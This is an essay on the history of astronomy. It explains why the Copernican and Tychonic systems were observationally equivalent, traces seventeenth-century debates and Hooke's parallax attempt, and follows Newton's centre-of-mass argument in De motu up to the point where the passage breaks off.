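# Newton's Principia and the acceptance of a Sun-centred system before stellar parallax was measured

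## Two arrangements of the planets that looked the same from Earth

Isaac Newton's *Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica* ("Mathematical Principles of Natural Philosophy"), or *Principia*, appeared in 1687. Newton set out three laws of motion and a theory of gravitation, and used them to account for the motions of the planets, the Moon, the comets and the tides. Astronomers had disputed for about a century whether the Earth goes round the Sun once a year or the Sun goes round the Earth, and one of Newton's conclusions bore on this question.

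By Newton's time the dispute had come down to two arrangements. In the Sun-centred system, which Nicolaus Copernicus published in 1543, the Earth is one of six planets that go round the Sun. In the Tychonic system, which the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe published in 1588, the Earth rests, the Moon and the Sun go round it, and the other five planets go round the Sun. Galileo's telescopic observations had discredited the much older system of Ptolemy, in which the planets circle the Earth rather than the Sun, by showing that Venus passes through a full set of phases. Tycho's system was consistent with those phases because its Venus also circles the Sun. Nobody could tell the Copernican and Tychonic systems apart by watching the planets. Measuring a small yearly shift in the positions of the stars could have settled the question, but astronomers had no accepted measurement of that shift until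 1838.

### The two systems after Kepler

Planets drift eastward among the stars for most of the year, but each occasionally slows, turns back and traces a loop. In the Sun-centred system, Mars only appears to loop, because the faster Earth overtakes it and makes it seem to fall behind. In the Tychonic system, Mars really does move in loops, because it orbits the Sun while the Sun orbits the Earth. Both systems match the observed timing and size of the loops.

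Tycho, the best observer of his age, understood exactly what Copernicus had gained and kept all of it except the moving Earth. He thought the Earth too heavy and sluggish to move in this way, he believed the idea contradicted Scripture, and he had looked for the yearly shift of the stars with the finest naked-eye instruments yet built and found nothing. In his system the path of Mars crosses the path of the Sun, so solid spheres could not carry both, as the old cosmology required, and Tycho gave up the spheres. The historian Thomas Kuhn, in *The Copernican Revolution*, calls the result an almost perfect compromise and reports that it won over most of the technically able astronomers who could not accept a moving Earth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton’s Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, G. D. Cassini, the leading observational astronomer of the later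 seventeenth century, was still a Tychonist.

(The daily turning of the sky is a separate matter. Tycho made the heavens whirl round a motionless Earth every day, but other astronomers held a version of his system in which the Earth spins on the spot. The dispute that concerns Newton here is about the yearly motion.)

Johannes Kepler, a convinced Copernican who inherited Tycho's observations, changed the details of the planetary orbits a great deal. Copernicus and Tycho had both built their orbits out of combined circles. Kepler replaced these with three rules, the first two published in 1609 and the last in 1619:

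- Each planet moves on an ellipse, a slightly flattened circle, with the Sun at one of its two foci, a little off the centre.
- The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps equal areas in equal times (the area law), so that a planet moves faster when it is nearer the Sun.
- The square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its mean distance from the Sun (the harmonic rule).

By the harmonic rule, the square of a planet's period equals the cube of its mean distance from the Sun, if periods are measured in years and distances in units of the Earth's mean distance. Mars has a period of 1.881 and a mean distance of 1.524, and both the square and the cube come to 3.54. For Jupiter, with 11.86 and 5.20, both come to about 141. The rule compares bodies that orbit the same centre, which need not be the Sun. The first "phenomenon" Newton lists in *The Mathematical Principles*, the English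 version of the *Principia*, is that Jupiter's moons obey the area law and the harmonic rule round Jupiter.

Kepler's rules were not yet established laws before 1687. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, positions calculated from them could miss the observed planet by as much as a quarter of the Moon's width. Newton knew seven methods of calculating orbits, all about equally good, and only Kepler's and that of the English astronomer Jeremiah Horrocks used the area law. Even the ellipse might have been only a convenient approximation. The orbit of Mars, on which Kepler had worked for years, is just 0.4 per cent narrower than it is long.

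Kepler saw his laws as part of a Sun-centred universe, but a Tychonist could adopt nearly all of their content. He could put the five planets on Kepler's ellipses round the Sun, and send the Sun round the Earth on an ellipse of the same shape and size as the one Kepler gave the Earth. The area law would still hold for that orbit, because the line between the Earth and the Sun sweeps out the same areas whichever body is treated as fixed. The harmonic law would still hold for the five planets, but the Tychonist could no longer count the Earth as a sixth planet that fits it, with a period of one year and a distance of one astronomical unit.

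### Why the planets appear in the same directions

A small calculation shows why the borrowing works. We can draw the Sun-centred system as a flat map with circular orbits, the Sun at (0, 0) and the Earth–Sun distance as the unit. Suppose the Earth is at (1, 0) and Mars is at (0.9, 1.2), which is 1.5 units from the Sun and close to its real distance. Subtracting the Earth's position from all three bodies puts the Earth at (0, 0), the Sun at (−1, 0) and Mars at (−0.1, 1.2). Three months later, the Earth has gone a quarter of the way round, to (0, 1), and Mars has moved to about (−0.3, 1.47). Subtracting the Earth's new position puts the Earth back at (0, 0), the Sun at (0, −1) and Mars at about (−0.3, 0.47).

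| | First date, Sun at rest | First date, Earth at rest | Three months later, Sun at rest | Three months later, Earth at rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Earth | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Mars | (0.9, 1.2) | (−0.1, 1.2) | (−0.3, 1.47) | (−0.3, 0.47) |

The columns with the Earth at rest show the Tychonic system. The Earth stays at the origin, the Sun has travelled a quarter of a circle round it, and Mars is still 1.5 units from the Sun.

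An observer on Earth sees Mars in the direction of the arrow from the Earth to Mars. On the first date, with the Sun at rest, that arrow is (0.9 − 1, 1.2 − 0), or (−0.1, 1.2). With the Earth at rest, the Earth is at the origin and the arrow is still (−0.1, 1.2). The arrow to the Sun is (−1, 0) in both systems, so in both Mars appears 85 degrees from the Sun. Three months later it appears 147 degrees from the Sun in both. In general, if E and M are the positions of the Earth and Mars, putting the Earth at rest subtracts E from both, which leaves the difference M − E unchanged. The same is true for orbits of any shape, in three dimensions, and for any other planet.

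The arrows agree in length as well as in direction. On the second date Mars is 0.56 units from the Earth, closer than the Sun is, whether the Earth or the Sun is at rest. Distances, apparent sizes and phases therefore match too, and an astronomer observing the other planets from Mars or Jupiter would be no better able to tell which arrangement was correct.

Kuhn makes the same point with an imaginary clockwork model in which one rigid arm joins the Earth to the Sun and another joins the Sun to Mars. The model runs as Tycho's system when the Earth is bolted to the table, and as Copernicus's when the Sun is bolted down instead, with the gears unchanged. More accurate observations of the planets could not decide between the two systems, because any correction to an orbit in one carries over to the other by the same subtraction. Kepler's great improvement in accuracy therefore did not, on its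 own, settle the question.

### The yearly shift of the stars

The stars are the exception. Tycho placed them on a sphere centred on the resting Earth, and they take no part in the Sun's yearly circle. On his system a star therefore keeps its place among the other stars all year. If the Earth moves, an observer sees the star from one side of the orbit in January and from the other side in July, from two points that lie two Earth–Sun distances apart, and a nearby star ought to swing to and fro against more distant ones. (Had Tycho let the stars circle along with the Sun, the subtraction would have covered them too, and his system would have produced the same swing.)

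Stellar parallax is the name for this small yearly shift. As a measured quantity it is half of the full swing, which equals the angle that the Earth–Sun distance would fill for someone looking from the star. The sum is short. For so thin a triangle the angle is simply the base divided by the length, as UNLV (the University of Nevada, Las Vegas) derives in its notes on the subject. If the star is *d* Earth–Sun distances away, the angle is 1/*d* in radians, and one radian contains 206,265 seconds of arc, so

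parallax in seconds of arc = 206,265 / *d*.

A second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree. Perryman (2012), in *The History of Astrometry*, compares it to a metre seen from about two hundred kilometres. A star 10,000 times as far away as the Sun would have a parallax of 20.6 seconds. A star 600,000 times as far away would have a parallax of 0.34 seconds, or about seven centimetres seen from forty kilometres.

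Tycho's instruments were accurate to about one minute of arc, or sixty seconds, so he could have missed the 41-second full swing of a star 10,000 times as far away as the Sun. He realised this and concluded that if the Earth moved, the gap between Saturn and the stars would have to be seven hundred times the distance from the Sun to Saturn. Saturn is between nine and ten times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, which puts the stars at about 6,700 Earth-Sun distances. At that distance the full swing would be about one minute, the smallest he could hope to detect. Tycho thought so much empty space absurd, but Copernicus had already accepted it. The missing shift was therefore evidence for a resting Earth only if one also had some reason to think the stars were fairly near, and nobody had measured their distance.

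A positive result would have counted for much more, and many people tried to get one. The English experimenter Robert Hooke announced in 1674 that he had found a parallax for the star Gamma Draconis and that it refuted Tycho. His figure would put the star at 16,500 Earth–Sun distances, according to Big Think's *How far away are the stars?*, but his result did not hold up. The first parallax to win general acceptance was Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel's of 1838, for the star 61 Cygni. *The First Stellar Parallaxes Revisited* (Reid and Menten, 2020) gives his value as 0.314 seconds of arc, against a modern value of 0.286. Seventeenth-century instruments could not measure an angle that small.

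### Underdetermination, and the question of forces

Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence fits two or more incompatible theories and so is not enough to choose between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends ten dollars on apples at one dollar each and oranges at two. He cannot have bought six oranges, but he may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. The entry distinguishes transient underdetermination, in which the evidence so far is insufficient, from a permanent kind, in which no possible evidence would help. The choice between Copernicus and Tycho was permanently underdetermined if one considered only the relative positions of the Sun and planets, but it was transient once the stars were included, because a good enough telescope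 would eventually either detect parallax or show that the stars had to be even farther away for it to remain undetected.

New evidence could also come from studying the causes of motion, which did not require a better telescope. All the relative positions are the same in both systems, but the systems differ in which bodies are really moving, and therefore in what must be pushing or pulling them. Astronomers who could explain why bodies move as they do might be able to tell which arrangement is physically possible. Kepler and Descartes had each tried this by proposing a mechanism, but neither had ended the dispute.

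Newton's attempt rests on three ideas. *Inertia* is the tendency of a body to stay at rest, or to keep moving in a straight line at a steady speed, unless something acts on it. A *force* is anything that acts on a body to change that state. In the translation that The Physics Hypertextbook prints beside his Latin, Newton adds that a force "consists in the action only" and does not remain in the body afterwards. A planet therefore needs no force to keep it moving, but it does need one to bend its path, because otherwise it would fly off in a straight line. Newton's example, in the English text at Reed College, is a lead ball that gunpowder fires horizontally from a mountaintop and that only gravity pulls down from its straight course. *Mass* is the quantity of matter in a body, which Newton measured by its density and volume together. The more mass a body has, the more force it takes to change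 its motion by a given amount. Mass therefore matters in deciding which of two bodies is circling the other, although it plays no part in the table of positions above.

Newton published the Principia in 1687, and Bessel published his measurement of stellar parallax in 1838. For the 151 years in between, astronomers lacked the direct observation that was supposed to distinguish the two systems, yet they stopped treating the Earth's motion as an open question well before that period ended. Perryman places this acceptance before the serious race to measure parallax, and says that people looked for the shift because they were already sure it had to be there.

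A common explanation is that the *Principia* convinced astronomers that the planets orbit the Sun. Schliesser, in *Newton's Principia*, holds that Newton "decisively settled" the status of the Copernican hypothesis. The strongest version of this claim is that astronomers had accepted the Sun-centred system by about 1700 because of Newton's book. This needs testing, because it could be wrong in more than one way. Astronomers who were already Copernicans in 1686 had not been persuaded by a book published in 1687. Those who became Copernicans in the 1690s may have accepted that the Earth moves while rejecting the theory of gravitation that was supposed to prove it. And thirteen years is a short time for a difficult Latin treatise to persuade astronomers across Europe, particularly in France, where, as Perryman notes, Newton's ideas had to compete with those of Descartes.

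## Before 1687: Why many astronomers already accepted a moving Earth

In 1674, thirteen years before the *Principia*, Robert Hooke, a well-placed Londoner, wrote that "the more knowing and judicious" had sided with Copernicus. Most other people, he said in *An Attempt to Prove the Motion of the Earth from Observations*, rejected a moving Earth out of ignorance or prejudice. Hooke had an interest in saying so, and he conceded two pages later that some great astronomers and geometers still held out. But if he was even roughly right, the *Principia* did less to convert astronomers than is commonly told, at least in England, because many of them had accepted a moving Earth before Newton wrote it.

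### How opinion stood from 1650 to 1687

Nobody has a reliable count, for any country, of the astronomers who accepted a moving Earth in these years. The historian of mathematics Blåsjö (2021), in *Galileo, Ignoramus*, counts fifteen committed Copernicans before 1600 but warns against relying on the number. Some believers kept quiet because the opinion was dangerous, and many astronomers who had rejected Ptolemy had adopted Tycho's system instead. Catholics had more reason to fear punishment after 1616, when their Church condemned the doctrine. The historian Noel Swerdlow, quoted by Blåsjö, judged that the Copernican theory had "pretty much swept the field by the middle" of the seventeenth century. This is an expert's impression, and it fits poorly with the evidence from outside England.

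Some evidence that working astronomers already accepted a moving Earth comes from England. Thomas Streete and Vincent Wing wrote handbooks that a student in the 1660s could use to learn to calculate planetary positions, and both placed the Sun at the centre. According to Schliesser, Newton began with Streete's *Astronomia Carolina*.

The Dutch Republic is much better documented. Vermij (2002), in *The Calvinist Copernicans*, examined its universities' textbooks and disputations (printed theses that students defended in public). He found that in the second half of the seventeenth century all the professors who called themselves Cartesians, or followers of Descartes, were Copernicans, and all the others rejected Copernicus, though he allows that exceptions may turn up. The declared Cartesians were a small minority. Henricus Regius, at Utrecht, wrote in 1654 that the Copernican arrangement was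 among those that fitted the phenomena best, but he did not add until the 1661 edition that his own Cartesian version of it was "the true and only one". Alexander de Bie, professor of mathematics at Amsterdam, argued in 1659 that reason could not decide whether the heavens or the Earth turned. "Were I a heathen, I would keep to Copernicus," he wrote, but as a Christian he held that the Earth rests. Nicolaus Shepheard, who took his degree at Utrecht in 1661, also found it hard to choose between Copernicus and Tycho on physical grounds, and chose Tycho out of reverence for Scripture.

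Both sides made very little use of astronomy in their arguments. Long after their countryman Christiaan Huygens had discovered Saturn's ring and found only one moon, Dutch philosophers still gave the planet two moons because Descartes had done so in 1644. Vermij's survey therefore measures the opinion of university teachers, most of whom knew little astronomy. Among them, a moving Earth was a minority view as late as the 1680s.

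Opinion in France was mixed. Pierre Gassendi's textbook of 1647 set out the Copernican and Tychonic systems in separate sections. Marin Mersenne, a friar who read Galileo with enthusiasm and corresponded with scientists across Europe, died in 1648 without finding a proof strong enough to make him challenge the Church. Cassini, who worked in Paris, kept to Tycho's system.

Educated readers who were not astronomers seem to have been easier to persuade. Bernard le Bovier de Fontenelle published his *Conversations on the Plurality of Worlds* in Paris in 1686, a year before the *Principia*. In the book, a philosopher explains the heavens to a marquise over several evenings in a garden. She settles for Copernicus on the first evening because Tycho's system, in which the other large bodies go round the Sun but the Earth does not, strikes her as contrived. Later the philosopher teaches her Descartes'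 theory of whirlpools, and she never asks for a measurement. Fontenelle wrote for people without Latin or mathematics, and he evidently expected them to find a moving Earth amusing and reasonable. His book is good evidence of what one could say in a Paris drawing room, but poor evidence of what astronomers believed.

Further south, and among the Jesuits generally, astronomers supported Tycho's system in print. Giovanni Battista Riccioli, a Jesuit astronomer at Bologna, published 77 arguments against the Copernican system in 1651. We cannot tell how many Catholic astronomers wrote as Tychonists from conviction and how many from obedience, so even if someone counted them, the total would mean little. The historian Christopher Graney has argued that the science of the time favoured a stationary Earth. Blåsjö replies that this holds only if one treats Galileo's arguments as the whole scientific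 case for Copernicus and leaves out Kepler's. Galileo's *Dialogue* of 1632 compared Copernicus with Ptolemy and so avoided the harder opponent, Tycho, whom Kepler had challenged directly.

### Kepler's arguments against Tycho

In a textbook of 1620, Kepler used the sizes of the Sun, planets and moons to argue that the Earth moves. Saturn, Jupiter, Mars, Venus and Mercury circle the Sun and are smaller than it. The Moon is smaller than the Earth, and Jupiter's four moons are smaller than Jupiter. In every case on which the systems of Tycho and Copernicus agree, the smaller body circles the larger one. Tycho's Sun would be the only exception, because it would circle the smaller Earth.

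The premise about the Sun was safe, although nobody knew the Sun's size at all well. Hooke lists estimates of the width of the Earth's orbit that run from about 1,100 to 15,000 Earth diameters, and he takes the orbit to be two hundred times as wide as the Sun. The Sun then comes out somewhere between 5.5 and 75 times as wide as the Earth. (The modern figure is 109.)

This argument needs a reason why width should matter. Blåsjö defends Kepler with a lead ball and a ping-pong ball tied together with string. The ping-pong ball, when flicked, circles the lead one, but the lead ball rolls straight on and drags the other behind it. This happens because the lead ball is heavier, and a balloon would circle a much smaller lead pellet in the same way. Nobody in 1620 could weigh the Sun. Tycho had thought the Earth was heavy, sluggish and unfit for motion, and a follower of his could accept that the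 Sun was enormous and still suppose it was light. Kepler had found a striking pattern among the bodies whose motions were not in dispute, but he had no law to show that the pattern must continue.

Kepler also argued from the planets' latitudes. A planet's latitude is its distance north or south of the Sun's yearly path across the sky, and it varies in a complicated way. Copernicus had explained this variation badly because he made the planes of the planets' orbits meet at the centre of the Earth's orbit. Kepler made them meet in the Sun, which Kuhn calls the first significant progress on the problem since Ptolemy. Each planet then stays in one plane, tilted at a fixed angle, and the Earth's motion accounts for the rest of the variation in its latitude.

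The orbit of Mars, for example, is tilted by 1.85 degrees to the Earth's. If we treat both orbits as circles and again use the Earth–Sun distance as the unit, Mars at its highest point is about 0.049 units above the plane of the Earth's orbit. If the Earth is then on the same side of the Sun as Mars, the planet is 0.52 units away and appears about 5.4 degrees north. If the Earth is on the far side, Mars is 2.52 units away and appears only 1.1 degrees north. The height is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the distance between the two planets.

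If the Earth is at rest, Mars does not stay in one plane, but bobs up and down as it loops round the Earth. Blåsjö takes this to count heavily against Tycho, because a sling or a spinning wheel easily produces motion in a flat circle, while it is hard to think of anything that would make a body circle and bob in step. A Tychonist could still reproduce every latitude exactly. If the Sun carried Mars's tilted plane along with it, always parallel to itself, the subtraction in the table above would give the same latitudes. Kepler's objection therefore rested on an expectation rather than an observation. It has force only for someone who already expects the heavens to work like slings and wheels, as a great many people did by the middle of the century.

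Kepler also proposed that the Sun sends out rays of force that push the planets along their orbits. In his theory, the rays spread out only in the plane of the planets' orbits, so at twice the distance half as many strike a planet, and it moves at half the speed. This rule is not quite right, but Kepler used it to work out the orbit of Mars, thought it equivalent to the area law, and used the two interchangeably. The Sun had to be in the middle because it pushed the planets. Few astronomers believed in the rays. Ismaël Boulliau, a French astronomer who accepted both the moving Earth and the ellipse, dismissed Kepler's physics as "figments".

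### Accurate tables and several ways to make them

Kepler impressed astronomers with his *Rudolphine Tables* of 1627, which let them calculate where a planet would be on any date. Kuhn calls them clearly better than all earlier tables. Their reputation rose greatly in 1631, when Gassendi, in Paris, watched Mercury cross the face of the Sun, as Kepler had predicted. Kuhn thinks the tables would eventually have converted all astronomers to Copernicus's system even without the telescope. If so, astronomers would have converted out of habit and convenience, since a Tychonist could calculate from the same tables.

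The accuracy of the tables did not show that Kepler was right about the Sun's force either. Boulliau, Streete and Wing each replaced the area law with another rule, and Schliesser reports that their results were about as good. In the simplest such rule, the planet turns at a steady rate as seen from the empty focus of its ellipse, the one without the Sun. The planet still moves fastest when it is near the Sun, as the area law requires. For Mars, the two rules never differ by more than about seven and a half minutes of arc as seen from the Sun, or a quarter of the Moon's apparent width, and a small correction removes most of that difference.

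The substitute rule has no physical basis, since there is nothing at the empty focus to push or pull a planet. If such a rule could match Kepler's, then good predictions were not evidence for the solar force from which Kepler had derived his. An astronomer in 1670 could therefore use the best tables in Europe without having any opinion about what moves the planets.

### Falling bodies and inertia

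The oldest physical objection to a moving Earth is that we would notice the motion. By modern figures, the Earth travels along its orbit at about 30 kilometres a second. A stone dropped from a 50-metre tower takes a little over three seconds to land, and the Earth moves some 95 kilometres in that time. If the stone did not share the Earth's motion, the tower would leave it far behind.

Because of inertia, a stone dropped from a tower on a moving Earth still lands at the tower's foot. The stone is moving with the tower before its release and keeps that motion as it falls. The Earth's path around the Sun curves by only about one degree a day, far too little to matter during a three-second fall. Galileo argued this from the behaviour of things aboard a ship, and in 1640 Gassendi tested it on a moving galley off Marseille, where balls dropped from the top of the mast landed at its foot.

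By the second half of the seventeenth century, even opponents of Copernicus had mostly stopped pressing the objection. Vermij finds that Dutch professors who followed Aristotle admitted that physical arguments could not refute the Earth's motion, which left them with only biblical arguments against it. He doubts that they had understood the answer to the objection, and thinks they had simply ignored the physical difficulties.

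Inertia could only answer an objection to a moving Earth, not prove that the Earth moves. It also ruled out the easiest proof, because if balls on a moving galley fall exactly as they do on one at anchor, falling balls cannot reveal which galley is moving. Huygens used this principle in the 1650s and 1660s to derive the laws of collision, by requiring that collisions look the same from a moving boat and from the bank.

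### The vortex theory

In his *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), René Descartes gave the Sun-centred system a mechanism that people found easy to believe, which Copernicus had lacked. Descartes denied that there is any empty space. A moving body must therefore push the matter in front of it, which pushes the matter in front of that, and since the last piece has no gap to move into, the chain has to close into a ring. In Descartes' account, a full universe therefore breaks up into whirlpools of fine matter, or vortices, each with a star at its centre. The Sun's vortex carries the planets round as an eddy carries corks, and a smaller vortex round the Earth carries the Moon. Johannes de Raei, who taught Descartes' physics at Leiden in the 1650s, used the Moon's own vortex to explain the tides.

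The theory also made it somewhat easier to avoid offending opponents of a moving Earth. The Earth does not move relative to the fluid next to it, so Descartes could say that in the proper sense it is at rest. De Raei told his students in 1655 that the Earth's motion relative to the Sun was "more optical than physical".

A single whirlpool with the Sun in the middle is easy to picture, but a Tychonist would have to picture the whole whirlpool, out beyond Saturn, swinging once a year round a small Earth inside it. Kuhn remarks that it is hard to imagine any physical mechanism producing motions like Tycho's. This was probably the most widely persuasive argument of the period for a moving Earth. However, it relied on what people could imagine, and Descartes had not derived the motion of a single planet from his fluid. Schliesser notes that his followers never produced a quantitative theory to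 rival Kepler's, and that Descartes' principles left it unclear whether the orbits were lasting regularities or would change as the vortex changed. Vermij concludes that Cartesian physics let people fit the Copernican system into a general view of nature, but solved none of the other problems that had made the system unacceptable.

Some Cartesians looked for a proper refutation of Tycho. Samuel Köleséri, a Hungarian who took his degree at Leiden in 1681, argued that the universe has no bounds and therefore no centre, so the Earth cannot be at the centre. This argument also rules out a Sun at the centre, and it does not refute Tycho's system, which needs only a stationary Earth, wherever that Earth is.

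### Hooke's attempt to observe the parallax

Hooke's book of 1674 gives the clearest account of where this left the question. He thought the Copernican system explained the appearances more simply and naturally, but he still called the arguments on both sides "but probabilities at best". He asked how we know that the world fits our idea of harmony, and whether the Earth might keep the Sun circling it by magnetic attraction while the planets circle the Sun. Each side could go on arguing like this forever, and only stellar parallax could settle the matter. Hooke called it the *experimentum crucis*, the crucial experiment, between Tycho and Copernicus.

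Tycho and Riccioli had said that there was no parallax, but Hooke replied that they could not have known. The naked eye can hardly separate two points less than a minute of arc apart, however large and finely divided the instrument. Kepler had guessed that the parallax was only about 24 seconds, and Riccioli about ten. Wooden instruments also swell in damp weather and metal ones in summer, and the air bends starlight by an amount that changes from day to day.

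Hooke tried to detect the Earth's motion by observing Gamma Draconis, a star in the head of the Dragon. He chose it because it passes almost exactly overhead in London, and air does not bend light that comes straight down. He cut a hole through the roof of his rooms at Gresham College and another through the floor below, fixed a lens with a focal length of 36 feet at the top, and lay on a couch at the bottom with the eyepiece above his face. Two plumb lines hanging from the lens mount gave him the vertical, so he needed to measure only how far north of the overhead point the star crossed. If the Earth goes round the Sun, that distance should change with the seasons.

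| Date in 1669 | Gamma Draconis north of the overhead point |
|---|---|
| 6 July | 2 minutes 12 seconds |
| 9 July | about the same |
| 6 August | 2 minutes 6 seconds |
| 21 October | 1 minute 48 to 50 seconds |

Hooke measured a shift of 22 to 24 seconds of arc in the star's position over fifteen weeks. He put the parallax, by which he meant the full yearly shift, at 27 or 30 seconds, and declared that it confirmed Copernicus against both Ptolemy and Tycho.

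On the last date Hooke also saw the star in daylight, without its glare, which helped him answer another objection. To the naked eye, a bright star looks like a small disc. If the disc is one minute of arc wide and the star's yearly swing is less than that, the star must be wider than the Earth's whole orbit. Riccioli and other anti-Copernicans had emphasised how enormous this would make the stars. Hooke found that most of the disc was an illusion and that what remained was well under a second of arc wide. With a parallax of 30 seconds, a star the size of the Sun would appear about 0.15 seconds wide, which his telescope could not rule out.

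The parallax he reported for Gamma Draconis was wrong. The star's true swing is about 0.04 arcseconds, hundreds of times smaller than his figure. His own account gives grounds for doubt. He made only four observations before illness and a broken lens stopped him, and he often returned to the instrument to find that the plumb lines had shifted by more than an arcminute, mainly because the tube on the roof warped in the sun. He readjusted everything before and after each observation, but the effect he was looking for was smaller than the drift. The book attracted attention at once. The mathematician James Gregory sent a letter about it, with a diagram, from Edinburgh in June 1675, which is now in the Royal Society's archive.

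Hooke's belief in a moving Earth did not depend on finding parallax. He says that if he had found none, he would have concluded that the stars were farther away, since an almost infinite universe did not seem absurd to him. Tychonists therefore had some reason to complain that this crucial experiment could refute only their side.

### An argument that a Tychonist would have to accept

By the 1680s Copernicans could offer many kinds of reasons, but each relied on something that a competent Tychonist could reject. Kepler's argument required a Sun that pushes the planets, Descartes's required a universe full of fluid, and that of Fontenelle's marquise required a distaste for exceptions. The two sides agreed on a large body of fact. *Tycho Brahe and Observational Astronomy*, a set of lecture notes from Tufts University, calls the position an impasse because these facts supported both systems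 equally.

An argument that ruled out Tycho's system would therefore have to start from motions that Tychonists accepted, such as those of the Moon, Jupiter's moons and the five planets round the Sun, and work out the forces from them. Hooke had part of such an argument. On the last pages of his *Attempt* he promised a new system of the world built on three suppositions: that all heavenly bodies attract one another, that a moving body goes straight on unless some force bends its path, and that the attraction is stronger at shorter distances. He had not found out how fast the attraction weakens with distance, so he could not calculate an orbit, and he left the problem to anyone with the time and skill to pursue it. He also could not compare the Sun's pull with the Earth's, and until someone could, a Tychonist could still say that the Earth's was stronger.

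## 1684–1685: Newton asks where the centre of mass lies

By January 1684 the astronomer Edmond Halley had concluded from the harmonic rule that the Sun's pull on the planets weakens with the square of the distance. But like Hooke ten years before, he could not work out what path a planet would follow under such a pull. He raised the problem in London with Hooke and with the architect Christopher Wren, who was also a good geometer. Wren had arrived at the same law but could get no further. Hooke said he had the proof and promised to show it to Wren, but he never did.

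In August Halley took the question to Cambridge. The story comes from John Conduitt, who married Newton's niece, and Ball, in *An Essay on Newton's "Principia"* (1893), repeats it. Newton answered at once that the path was an ellipse and that he had calculated it, but he could not find the calculation. His first attempt to redo it failed because he had drawn the ellipse carelessly. In November he sent Halley a tract of nine pages, *De motu* ("On motion"). (Ball thinks that only a few of its propositions went in November and that the tract itself followed over the winter.)

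In the tract Newton proved that a body sweeps out equal areas about a fixed centre if the only force on it points to that centre. He also proved that if a body moves in an ellipse under a force directed to one focus, the force must follow an inverse-square law. In both proofs the centre attracts the body, but nothing attracts the centre. Newton put the Sun there and did not consider the planets' effect on it. A Tychonist could therefore accept that the Sun attracts the five planets and still hold that the Sun goes round the Earth.

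### The two added laws

Newton soon enlarged the tract. The longer version, *De motu sphæricorum corporum in fluidis* ("On the motion of spherical bodies in fluids"), is now in Cambridge University Library. Smith, in *Newtonian Relativity*, dates it tentatively to December 1684, and Ball puts it no later than the spring of 1685. Newton had called his starting assumptions hypotheses, and he now changed the word to "laws". Two of them were new:

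- The motions of bodies within a space are the same among themselves whether the space rests or moves steadily in a straight line without turning.
- The actions of bodies on one another do not change the motion or rest of their common centre of mass.

The centre of mass is the balance point. If a mass of 10 and a mass of 1 sit at the ends of a weightless rod 11 units long, the rod balances 1 unit from the heavy end and 10 units from the light end, because 10 × 1 equals 1 × 10.

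Both laws came partly from earlier work. Huygens had used the first to solve collision problems, and in 1669 he announced as "a wonderful law of nature" that a collision leaves the motion of the common centre of mass unchanged, though he had verified this only for spheres. Newton extended it from colliding bodies to bodies that act on one another in any way, including across millions of miles.

Newton's reason for the extension was weak at first. In the Latin text that Ball prints, he says the law about the centre of mass follows from the law about steady motion, but it does not. If the Sun pulled a planet and the planet did not pull back, the two would still move in the same way aboard a steadily moving ship as on land, so the law about steady motion would hold. But the planet would fall towards a Sun that stayed still, and their centre of mass would move with the planet.

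Under the third law of motion, when one body acts on another, the second acts back equally in the opposite direction, which rules out such a one-sided pull. Newton had added this law by the summer of 1685. The two laws of the enlarged tract then became consequences of his laws of motion, and in the *Principia* they are Corollary 4 (the centre of mass) and Corollary 5 (steady motion).

### Why mutual pulls cannot move the centre of mass

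To prove this for two bodies, let them have masses m₁ and m₂ and move along one line with velocities v₁ and v₂.

1. For a short time t, the second body pulls the first with a force F. Mass times velocity for the first body, m₁v₁, then changes by Ft.
2. By the third law, the first body pulls the second with a force −F, so m₂v₂ changes by −Ft.
3. The sum m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ changes by Ft − Ft, which is zero.
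4. The centre of mass lies at (m₁x₁ + m₂x₂)/(m₁ + m₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the positions of the bodies. Its velocity is therefore (m₁v₁ + m₂v₂)/(m₁ + m₂). The top of this fraction does not change, and neither do the masses, so the velocity stays the same.

The centre of mass either stays at rest or keeps moving in a straight line at the same speed. This holds even if the force changes in size or direction, because the cancellation happens at every moment. In three dimensions, the same steps apply to each direction separately.

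In the example with masses of 10 and 1, the heavy body is at 0 and the light one at 11, so the centre of mass is at 1. Without the rod, the two bodies start from rest and attract each other with equal force, but the light one picks up speed ten times as fast. By the time it has moved 5 units, to 6, the heavy body has moved half a unit, to 0.5. The centre of mass is at (10 × 0.5 + 1 × 6)/11, which is still 1.

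With more bodies, every pair contributes one Ft and one −Ft, which cancel however strong the force is. Three bodies make three pairs, and the Sun with its six known planets makes twenty-one. The proof does not depend on how the force varies with distance, so it would hold even if the inverse-square rule were wrong. It does require that nothing outside the system pulls on the bodies, a condition Newton included in Corollary 4.

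### Which body stays nearest the centre

Now let the same two bodies circle each other, always 11 units apart. *De motu* shows that, for a given period, the force needed to hold a body on a circle is proportional to the radius. The force is also proportional to the body's mass. To compare three arrangements, we choose units in which a mass of 1 on a circle of radius 1 needs a force of 1.

| What rests | Heavy body's circle | Light body's circle | Force needed on heavy body | Force needed on light body |
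|---|---|---|---|---|
| The light body | 11 | 0 | 110 | 0 |
| The heavy body | 0 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| The centre of mass | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

By the third law the two forces must be equal, and only the last arrangement satisfies this. Neither body can stay at rest while the other circles it. So Tycho was wrong, and strictly speaking so was Copernicus, if he meant that the Sun stands still. But the heavy body moves much less than the light one. If its mass were 1,000 instead of 10, its circle would have a radius of only 0.011 units.

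For a century astronomers had asked which body rests at the centre. The philosopher Robert DiSalle (2020), in *Absolute space and Newton's theory of relativity*, argues that Newton thought this question was badly framed, because in a system of interacting bodies only the centre of mass keeps a steady motion. The closest question that can be answered is which body stays nearest to the centre of mass. In the enlarged tract, Newton answered that it is the Sun, because the centre of mass is always inside the Sun or close to it, wherever the planets are. He concluded that "the Copernican system is proved a priori".

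Newton gave no masses or calculations in that passage. Under the third law the heavier body moves less, but the law does not determine which body is heavier. If the Earth had been much heavier than the Sun, the same reasoning would have put the centre of mass close to the Earth and favoured Tycho. The conclusion therefore depended on how well Newton knew the masses, and he did not publish a calculation of them until 1687.

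### What steady motion leaves undecided

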